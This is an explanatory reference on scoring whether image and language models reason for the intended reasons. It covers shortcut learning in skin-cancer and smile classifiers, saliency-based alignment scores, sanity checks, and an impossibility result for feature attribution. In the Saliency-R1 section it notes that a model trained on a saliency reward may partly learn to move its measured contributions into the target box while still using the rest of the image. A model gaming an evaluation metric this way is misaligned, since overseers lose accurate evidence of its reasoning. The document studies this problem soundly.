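# Measuring whether a model's reasoning matches human intentions: alternatives to saliency-based metrics

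## What would it mean to measure whether a model reasons as people intend?

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples. Its developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training, but accuracy doesn't show how the model reached those answers. Interpretability and alignment researchers have therefore looked for scores that rate whether a model decides on the grounds its developers and users intended. The best-known of these scores compare a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that influenced the model's answer, with the parts that people consider relevant. Other proposals compare a model's mistakes with people's, change an input to see whether the answer changes, or grade the reasoning that a language model writes out.

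### Right answers, wrong reasons

Skin cancer diagnosis is a standard example. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions with violet ink before cutting them out, so ink can appear more often in photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, than in photographs of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without surgical pen marks. Without ink, the network detected 22 of the melanomas and wrongly flagged 17 of the moles. With ink, it detected all 23 melanomas but wrongly flagged 58 moles, so its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it cleared) fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the network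 wrongly flagged 3 moles. They suspect that inked melanomas were too common among the roughly 120,000 training images.

Now suppose a hospital had tested this network only on its own archive, in which surgeons had inked most of the melanomas and few of the moles. The network would have given more right answers because of the ink.

Accuracy can't expose this, because two models that give the same answer to every test picture get the same accuracy, however they reached those answers. Test pictures also tend to share the quirks of the training pictures, since developers commonly make both sets by splitting one collection at random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task. A model must tell stars from moons, but the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The model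 can use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on pictures of this sort, so testing on more of them can't show which rule a model uses. The simple network that they trained had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once they moved the shapes around.

Real classifiers behave the same way. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two skin-lesion models with the same AUC of 85%. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion.) For one of them, maps of which parts of the image mattered put weight on the dark corners of the photograph. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a popular public collection in which about half of the benign images, and none of the cancerous ones, show a coloured patch such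 as a band-aid. A network trained on all the images had an AUC of 0.93 on the whole test set and 0.87 on the test images without patches. That drop is weak evidence that the network used the patches, because a network trained only on patch-free images dropped almost as far, from 0.93 to 0.88. Presumably the patched images are easy for any classifier. The scores therefore barely separate the two networks. Rieger and colleagues saw the shortcut in heat maps, where the network trained on all the images gave weight to the patches.

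The ink study found the model's shortcut by testing the same lesions with and without ink, which is very direct evidence. But this test only works when somebody already suspects the ink. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that for almost any real dataset, nobody can list every possible artefact in advance. A method that identifies the model's reasons directly is appealing because it could reveal ones nobody expected.

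Newer models still have this problem. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, a family of openly available models that take in both text and images. Painting purple dots on pictures of plain skin raised the probability that one of these models assigned to "malignant". Adding worked examples to the prompt removed the effect for lighter skin but not for darker skin. A model's reasons can therefore change with the prompt and the patient, so a score for those reasons strictly applies only to the conditions under which it was measured.

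### The terms

*Intended reasons* are the features, concepts or considerations that people want a model to base its decision on. Dermatologists already have a list of these for melanoma, the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses this rule to check what a skin classifier has learned.

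A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but that nobody intended the model to rely on. The correlation can be real. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians lay a small ruler beside lesions that worry them, so photographs with rulers do contain more cancers, and a model that reacts to rulers will often be right. Whether a feature counts as spurious may also depend on where it appears in the image. *From What to How* (2025) describes a melanoma classifier that treated a red hue as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Manipulating the red in the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. But colour is one of the ABCDE criteria for recognising melanoma, so redness in the lesion itself could be legitimate evidence.

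A *saliency map* gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part mattered to the model's output. For example, if a model labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog's head, the pixels of the head are estimated to have mattered to that label (MIT News, *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*). *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a saliency method as a function $E$ that takes an image $I$ and a classifier $f$ and returns a grid $S = E(I, f)$ of the same height and width as the image, with one number per pixel. For text, there is one number per word or word fragment. Some methods compute these numbers by hiding pieces of the input and measuring how the output changes. Others use the gradient, which is how steeply the output would change with each pixel. This approach is also called feature attribution.

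*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. If ink drove the answer, a faithful map marks the ink.

*Plausibility* is how convincing or human-like an explanation looks, whether or not it is faithful. A saliency map that outlines the ragged border of a mole is plausible to a dermatologist, even if the network was responding to ink beside the mole.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think it dangerous to blur the two properties. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here. They add that people cannot judge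 faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would not need one if they already understood the model. An auditor hopes for explanations that are faithful but implausible. For example, a saliency map that correctly shows a model relying on the dark corners of a photograph is useful because the reasoning it reveals looks absurd.

Six years later, the definitions still hold, and faithfulness is still hard to test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and different proxies can disagree. Sun also describes agreement with the passages that human annotators highlight as a proxy for plausibility. Many scores of a model's reasons are built on that same agreement. When a saliency map agrees with the annotators, it looks right to people,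 but this is evidence that the model is right for the right reasons only if the map is also faithful.

### What every metric contains

Every metric that this reference discusses has the same skeleton: an estimate of the model's reasons, a statement of the intended reasons, and a rule for comparing them. Write $\hat r_f(x)$ for the estimated reasons of model $f$ on input $x$, $r^*(x)$ for the intended ones and $c$ for the comparison rule. A typical score is then an average over $N$ test inputs:

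$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(\hat r_f(x_i),\, r^*(x_i)\big)$$

*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, uses this form for images, with a saliency map as the estimate and a region that people consider relevant as the statement. Rieger and colleagues use the same comparison during training. They add a penalty for wrong explanations to the usual penalty for wrong answers, so that the network learns to be "right for the right reasons". Other metrics use different kinds of estimates and statements.

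| Kind of metric | Estimate of the model's reasons | Statement of the intended reasons | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-based alignment score | Saliency map | Region that people marked as relevant | Overlap of map and region |
| Comparison of mistakes | Which items the model gets wrong | Which items people get wrong | How far the errors coincide |
| Counterfactual test | How the output moves when one feature changes | Which changes ought to matter | Whether the output moved as it should |
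| Grading of written reasoning | Chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer | Reasons that experts give | Verdict of a human or automatic grader |

Some rows fit less closely than others. People's mistakes, for example, are only a proxy for what people intend, used on the theory that two systems that make similar mistakes probably work in similar ways.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

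Each part of the measurement can go wrong even when the others are fine. Suppose a skin classifier gets a low score. The classifier may rely on ink, in which case the score is correct, but the low score could also have other causes.

A saliency map's estimate of what a network uses may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this by building networks for which they knew what the predictions relied on. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer carried any information about the label. Then they altered the images of one class only, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. A network that does much better than chance on such data has to be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95% accuracy, and for those a correct saliency map should put nearly all of its weight inside the altered region. None of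 the five saliency methods did so consistently. The best on average, SHAP, put 69% of the weight there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. These networks shared one design and were trained on altered photographs, so the figures may not carry over to other models. Such errors can make a network's reasoning look better or worse than it is. For example, a map that spreads its weight over the bird gives a decent score to a network that does not use the bird at all.

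Some reasons can't be shown on a saliency map. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an image's overall brightness, which belongs to no particular set of pixels. They also observe that a map that highlights an object does not show which property of the object mattered. For example, a lesion's diameter is one of the intended reasons, and a ruler in the image provides the scale for measuring it. A model that measured the lesion against the ruler and a model that only detected the ruler might produce much the same map.

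The reference explanations may be wrong. Rieger and colleagues say that what counts as a right reason "depends entirely on the practitioner", and that wrong reference explanations will give a wrong model. In their own experiment, they found coloured patches automatically by looking for image segments whose colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. That may work for a collection of mostly light-skinned patients, but on darker skin the same rule could mark ordinary skin as a patch, and a sound classifier would then be penalised for using it. A reference can also be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues mention work that checked a cancer model's attributions against scientific knowledge, and object that a well-performing model may rely on other signals. If one of those signals turned out to be a real but undocumented sign of disease, the score would wrongly penalise the model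 for using it.

Finally, the comparison rule may be wrong for the purpose. Suppose annotators have drawn a box around a whole dog and the model uses only the head, which is a good basis for the label "dog". The model scores poorly if the rule measures how closely the two regions coincide, but gets full marks if the rule only checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. Bang and colleagues report both kinds of score for this reason.

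Although these scores are rough, they can still reveal gross failures. MIT News describes a dermatologist who used one of them, Shared Interest, to review a skin-cancer model's decisions. In about half an hour, he concluded that he could not trust the model because too many of its predictions relied on image artefacts. Angie Boggust, the lead developer of Shared Interest, cautions in the same article that the technique is only as good as the saliency methods it uses.

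### Human answers, human reasons and human intentions

So far this report has used "intended" without saying exactly what it means. A metric could compare a model with people in at least three respects, which are easy to confuse.

When labels come from people, accuracy measures how often a model's answers match human answers. Geirhos and colleagues warn against inferring anything more from it. They repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Human-like performance does not guarantee a human-like strategy in animals or neural networks, though people tend to assume it does.

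To match human reasons, a model must also reach its answer the way a person does. Some researchers treat this as a goal in its own right, called *cognitive alignment*. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, explains it with a model that reflects how a person ranks the factors in a decision, whereas an ordinary model would only predict which option the person picks.

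Matching what people intend also differs from matching how they reason, because people do not always reason as they would like to. Geirhos and colleagues discuss Amazon's tool for screening job applicants, which learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men. Even without applicants' names, it could infer gender from details such as the name of an all-women college. The tool imitated past hiring fairly well, and may even have picked up some of the recruiters' actual reasons, but it was not what a company wants from a hiring tool. In medicine, people may want a system that improves on human performance, so Geirhos and colleagues note that alignment with the human decision rule "does not always conform to our intention". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of cognitive alignment, allows for the same gap when it describes aligning AI with how individual users "think — or want to think".

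Intentions are also harder to establish than answers. Großmann points out that nobody can observe them directly, and that the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the intention beforehand, almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. The people who write the reference for a metric of reasons should therefore finish it before they see the model's maps, or they may approve whatever the maps show.

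It is not always obvious which of these targets a reference represents. An annotator's outline around a mole records what the annotator thinks should matter to the diagnosis, not how a dermatologist's eye moved or what determined the decision. It also omits most of the ABCDE criteria, because an outline can't express asymmetry, let alone change over time. A model could use only the area inside the outline and still judge the mole by something no dermatologist would accept.

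## How do saliency-based alignment scores work, and what do they reveal?

Bang and colleagues describe the usual way to calculate a saliency-based alignment score for an image classifier. It has five steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

### The calculation

A mask represents human judgment as a grid $H$, with a 1 for every pixel that people consider relevant and a 0 everywhere else. Drawing masks by hand is slow, so Bang and colleagues derive them from a dataset's existing labels. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show, they use the supplied rectangles around the labelled objects. For portraits, they build a region around the mouth from the labelled points at its left and right ends. For handwritten digits, which are white on black, they mark the bright pixels as relevant.

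The model's side of the comparison is a saliency map $S$, which Bang and colleagues compute with either Vanilla Gradients or Grad-CAM. Vanilla Gradients maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network, where each unit covers a whole patch of the image, so its maps are smooth and coarse.

Thresholding then turns the graded map into a second mask, $S'$. Pixels that score above a cut-off get a 1 and the rest get a 0. For Vanilla Gradients, Bang and colleagues set the cut-off at one standard deviation above the map's average, because they found that cutting at the average left broad, unfocused regions and cutting at two standard deviations above it sometimes left too little to evaluate. For Grad-CAM, the cut-off is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

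The fourth step compares the masks. Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S'|}{|H \cup S'|}$$

It runs from 0, when the masks don't touch, to 1, when they are identical. The Pointing Game (PG) ignores everything except the map's highest-scoring pixel:

$$\text{PG} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_p S_p \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

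Suppose the human mask covers 100 pixels and the model's region covers 50, all inside the mask. They overlap on 50 pixels and together cover 100, so the IoU is 0.5. The highest-scoring pixel always passes the cut-off, so it is one of the 50, and the result is a hit in the Pointing Game.

Lowering the cut-off makes the model's region grow until it fills the mask and then spills over the edge. The IoU rises from 0.5 to 1 when the region reaches 100 pixels and falls back to 0.5 at 200, even though the model and the image haven't changed. The Pointing Game counts a hit every time. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) tested ten cut-offs on four datasets and found this difference in practice. Pointing Game scores barely changed, while IoU was moderately sensitive to the cut-off.

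The last step is to average the results over all test images. For the Pointing Game, the average is the share of images with a hit. Bang and colleagues call this average *explanation alignment* and report it alongside accuracy.

Some variants need no cut-off. The energy-based Pointing Game divides the saliency inside the human mask by the saliency in the whole image, so a map with 60% of its weight inside the mask scores 0.6. Other scores replace the mask with recorded gaze. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) uses the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, some describing the scene and others saying what a person in it was paying attention to. It correlates their gaze maps with the attention weights of four image-captioning models, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of the image as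 it writes. Different people's gaze maps correlated at only about 0.25, so the paper gives each model's result as a percentage of that ceiling. The models reached between 47% and 89%, but the two that matched people best had diffuse maps that changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. A good match can therefore come from a map that hardly responds to the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same kind of normalised correlation and notes that recent object-recognition models agree with human attention less than earlier ones did.

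Saliency-based alignment scores need a baseline. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Pointing Game to compare ways of making saliency maps. Each method makes a map for a named object in a photograph and scores a hit if the map's highest point falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection, presumably because people tend to centre what they photograph. It scored 27.7% on COCO, whose pictures are more crowded. The best method scored 85.1% on VOC and 53.8% on COCO, so a score of 70% could be poor on VOC and excellent on COCO.

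Zhang and colleagues compared saliency-map methods on the same network, whereas Bang and colleagues compare networks using the same map method. Because the same score can be used to evaluate either, a comparison between two models is fair only if their maps come from the same method.

### Shared Interest and its eight patterns

A single IoU can describe very different behaviour. In the example above, a 50-pixel region inside the mask and a 200-pixel region around it both score 0.5. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, separate the two cases with two more numbers. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the human mask that the model's region covers, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the model's region that lies inside the human mask:

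$$\text{GTC} = \frac{|H \cap S'|}{|H|} \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|H \cap S'|}{|S'|}$$

The small region has a GTC of 0.5 and an SC of 1, and the large one has a GTC of 1 and an SC of 0.5. GTC and SC determine IoU, since $1/\text{IoU} = 1/\text{GTC} + 1/\text{SC} - 1$. IoU is never higher than either of them, and it doesn't show which one is low.

Boggust and colleagues sorted many examples from image and text models by these numbers and by whether the model's answer was correct, and found eight recurring patterns. The examples in the table come from an ImageNet classifier.

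| Overlap | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masks nearly coincide (high IoU) | *Human aligned*: "trailer truck", from almost every pixel in the box | *Confuser*: "motor scooter", from the right object, which has the label "moped" |
| Model uses part of the marked region (high SC, low GTC) | *Sufficient subset*: "tractor", from the tyre | *Insufficient subset*: "whippet", from the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart, where the label is "shopping cart" |
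| Model uses the marked region and its surroundings (high GTC, low SC) | *Context dependent*: "streetcar", from the car and the tracks | *Context confusion*: "harvester", for a trailer truck beside a field |
| Masks barely overlap (low IoU) | *Sufficient context*: "snowmobile", from the helmet | *Distractor*: "church", from a building behind a moped |

The bottom left cell is the most worrying, because accuracy counts these answers as successes. The same problem occurs with text, where the masks consist of words. For example, a model that predicted beer reviewers' aroma ratings got one review right because of the word "zilch", which described the taste.

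The patterns sort the cases, but a person still has to judge them. The dermatologist described by MIT News went through a melanoma classifier's decisions pattern by pattern and rejected it because it relied on artefacts. He was more open to the context-dependent images, where the model used both the lesion and the surrounding skin. Cancer cells can extend beyond the pigmented border, and he wondered whether the model was detecting subtle changes that doctors miss.

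Boggust and colleagues also showed the tool to a machine-learning researcher who had worked with the beer reviews before. He looked at reviews in which the model's salient words didn't overlap with the annotators' words, and found that some annotations were incomplete or wrong, which he had not noticed in his earlier analysis. Each of the two sessions involved only one expert, so they show what the tool can reveal but give little evidence of how often it would improve a decision.

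### Three experiments with whole models

Shared Interest helps people review a model's individual decisions. Explanation alignment summarizes those decisions as one number per model, and Bang and colleagues tested whether that number reveals problems that accuracy misses. In the first two experiments, they set up the shortcut themselves, so they knew what the scores should show.

The first used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers put a 5 × 5 coloured square in the top left corner of every picture. In one version, each digit had its own colour, so every 0 had a red square, every 1 an orange one, and so on. In the other, the colours were random. They trained a small network on each version.

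The second used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell whether the person was smiling, so the intended region was the mouth. Black-haired people in this collection smile more often than blond people, and the researchers exaggerated the pattern to 100 to 1 in the training images and 10 to 1 in the test images. They trained one network on these biased images and another on a balanced set.

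| Task and training data | Accuracy, shortcut in test images | Accuracy, shortcut removed | Pointing Game on intended region | IoU with intended region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.294 |
| Digits, colour gives answer | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.087 |
| Smiles, balanced hair colour | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% | 0.175 |
| Smiles, biased hair colour | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% | 0.005 |

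In both tasks, the model with the shortcut has higher accuracy when the test images also contain the shortcut, so a developer who compared only accuracy would choose the wrong model. The model without the shortcut has a much higher alignment score.

In the digit task, the researchers also checked the second model's saliency using the coloured square as the reference region instead of the digit. The model's top pixel fell inside the square in 93.7% of the images, while the top pixel of the model trained on random colours never did. The square fills about 3% of the picture, so chance can't explain this result.

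Still, the score understates how much the model used the digit's shape. With random colours, a model that used only colour would have been right about 10% of the time, but this one was right 46.1% of the time, so it must have learned something about the shapes as well. The Pointing Game records only one pixel per image, so the score can miss a feature that the model uses but relies on less.

The good model also scored modestly. Although it read 98.1% of the digits correctly, its most salient pixel fell outside the digit in 30% of the images, and its IoU was only 0.294. This may be partly because empty space matters too. The gap on the left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, but the mask counts only the white strokes.

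The smile task shows that the absolute scores mean little. The biased model scored 99.7% and 99.8% on the two common combinations, black-haired people smiling and blond people not smiling, but only 15.0% and 47.0% on the two rare ones. Its score of 0 on the mouth is consistent with this bias. But the balanced model, which did well in every group, pointed at the mouth in only 26.3% of the images. Bang and colleagues think it may have used the cheeks and eyes in the others, which they accept as equally good evidence of a smile. To a developer with only this model, 26.3% would look like a reason to reject it.

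For the third experiment, they trained three copies of the smile model on the balanced data and scored each against five regions of the face. The table gives the Pointing Game results for three of those regions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

Model A relied on the mouth, model B on the nose, and model C on both. Accuracy alone could not have revealed these differences. Bang and colleagues suggest that where people wear face masks, a developer might prefer a model that doesn't need to see the mouth.

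This result also complicates the second experiment. Model B, trained without the hair-colour bias, scored 0.2% on the mouth, close to the biased model's 0. The two mouth regions come from different annotations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a developer using only the mouth as a reference could hardly have told the biased model from a sound one that happened to use the nose. Copies of the same model differed from each other by more than the biased model differed from the balanced one.

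### What the scores add to accuracy

Comparing accuracies across hair colours, like photographing lesions with and without ink, only works when somebody already suspects the shortcut. The alignment scores needed only a statement of which part of the image should matter, such as the mouth for a smile or the digit itself, so they can flag a problem without a prior guess at the spurious feature.

Saliency-based alignment scores require someone to specify the right feature in advance, and the smile models show how much the scores depend on that choice. A sound model can score close to zero if the specified feature is too narrow, as with the mouth. When it is too broad, as with the skin, every model scores above 99%, so the score can't tell them apart. Scoring against several regions, as in the third experiment, is more informative, but someone then has to decide which regions are acceptable.

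A low score also doesn't show what the model is using. To find out, the developer has to look at the maps, or test a second region once they suspect one, as Bang and colleagues did with the coloured square. This is still much less work than checking every image.

### Scores as a training target

Researchers have since applied the same measures to models that answer questions about images in writing, and have begun to train models to score well on them. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model of this kind. Each question came with a box around the part of the image needed to answer it. The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers, the right format, and the share of its saliency that fell inside the box, which is the energy-based score described above. That share rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and the share of Pointing Game hits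 rose from 24.5% to 38.6%.

More than half of that gain did not depend on the saliency reward, since the same kind of training reached 25.3% and 32.6% without it. The reward did seem to improve answers, as the model trained with it scored 1.5% higher on average across nine benchmarks. A version trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method, which suggests that focusing on the right parts of the input and answering correctly often go together.

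The higher alignment scores are harder to interpret. Gong and colleagues needed a fast way to make saliency maps, so theirs count only what each part of the image contributes directly to the output. The maps leave out influence that passes through the model's intermediate steps, which the researchers consider minor, though they concede that slower methods may be more faithful. If the final test used the same mapping method as the reward, which seems likely, the model may partly have learned to shift its direct contributions into the box while still using the rest of the image indirectly. A higher score is therefore weaker evidence about this model's reasons than it would be for a model never trained on the score.

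## Why are saliency-based scores not enough?

In the digit and smile experiments, Bang and colleagues knew which shortcut each model had learned, and each shortcut appeared in its own part of the image. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has neither advantage. They must assume that the saliency map shows what the model used, and that knowing the location is enough to know the reason for its prediction. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

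### Does the map reflect the model?

Researchers have often judged saliency methods by how good the maps look. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be badly misleading, using two tests that don't rely on appearance.

The *model randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step, the researchers make a new saliency map and compare it with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change a lot.

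The *data randomisation test* scrambles the training labels instead. The researchers trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans left the explanations unchanged, those explanations could not have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

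Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which works like Vanilla Gradients but discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Such maps can look excellent because people expect an explanation to follow the object's outline.

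Integrated Gradients gave mixed results when researchers randomised parts of the network. The method sums the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two. Because of that multiplication, the image remains visible in the attributions almost regardless of the gradients. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An alignment score that used only the size of the attributions would therefore discard the signs, which depended most on the model.

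Later work confirmed the main finding but weakened the verdict on particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-tested the methods and found that every one that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. It used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the check. Presumably an ordinary photograph with one main object is a poor test, because the edges and the relevant pixels are in the same place.

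*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail the randomization test for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. Researchers still use the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it on 565 images but omits one of the original similarity measures because of this criticism.

Bang and colleagues used the two methods that passed the tests in 2018, so their scores avoid the worst failure. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for people who report saliency maps, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

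### Can a map expose a shortcut that nobody suspects?

A more demanding test is whether a saliency map helps someone find a shortcut that a network has learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added a signal to images in one class, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the same signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if its answer switched to the class trained with that signal more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, the figure was below 10%.

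They then made maps for images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, on a scale where two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. In each cell, the left number is for a network that relied on the tag and the right number is for one that ignored it.

| Saliency method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
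|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages maps over noisy copies of the image) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. With Vanilla Gradients on the dog photographs, the map for the network that ignored the tag was even closer to the ideal map. An alignment score built on such maps would penalise a sound model for a tag it doesn't use.

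Although Guided Backpropagation had failed the 2018 randomisation tests, it separated the two kinds of network at least as well as Vanilla Gradients on every task. It also produced the most false alarms on both the X-rays and the dogs. Choosing a method by the randomisation tests alone therefore seems unwise.

The maps failed in two other situations: none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and maps of images without the added signal gave little sign that a network relied on it. The second failure may matter less for alignment scores, because test images usually share the quirks of the training images, so they contain the ink or the tag that the map needs to mark.

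Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some knew beforehand about the possible spurious signals. When the classifier relied on such a signal, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the signals. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, but not enough to reject the model. The only group to reject it knew about the signals and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines.

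*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, introduces a measure that puts different kinds of explanation on one scale, and concludes that some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations. Unlike this user study, alignment scores also don't require anyone to notice something odd in a map, because a program adds up the misplaced saliency over the whole test set. The false alarms remain, but they do the least damage when the score compares two models of the same design on the same images, since a tag that attracts saliency regardless of the model should affect both.

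### An impossibility result

Better engineering can't remove every failure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers using the attribution for one feature to infer how the model behaves when that feature changes, such as whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear.

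*Completeness* means that the attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline. The baseline can be one reference input, such as a black image, or a collection, such as the training data. With $\Phi_j$ for the attribution of feature $j$ and $\mu$ for the baseline,

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

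*Linearity* applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. In such a model, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

A toy model with a single pixel as input shows the problem. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1, and the baseline is black. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal $f(0.8) - f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves between 0 and 0.8.

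- Model A outputs 0.3 at every brightness, so the attribution is 0, and the pixel indeed has no effect.
- Model B also outputs 0.3 for black, but falls to 0.1 at brightness 0.7 and then climbs steeply to 0.5 at 0.9. It passes through 0.3 at 0.8, so the attribution is again 0, although a small change in brightness moves the output a lot.
- Model C outputs 0.3 for black, rises to 0.9 by brightness 0.5 and stays there. The attribution is 0.6, although small changes around 0.8 do nothing.

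A zero attribution therefore doesn't show that the pixel is irrelevant, and a large one doesn't show that changing it would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can build such pairs of models for any input, any feature and any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart. If the attribution is the user's only evidence, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the chance that the user flags a model that depends on the feature, and specificity is the chance that they clear one that doesn't. Each is measured on the model where the user does worst. A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 on each, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

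The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes ones that behave as required near the input and differently elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and most attribution methods give the right answer.

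The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. People have used both in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero values of this kind as evidence that certain entry criteria did not affect the trials' measured outcome.

For very small changes, the theorem does not apply to Vanilla Gradients, one of the two methods behind Bang and colleagues' scores, because the gradient always shows correctly whether a small enough change would matter. But an auditor asking about ink or a hospital tag usually wants to know what would happen without it, and removing a tag is a large change.

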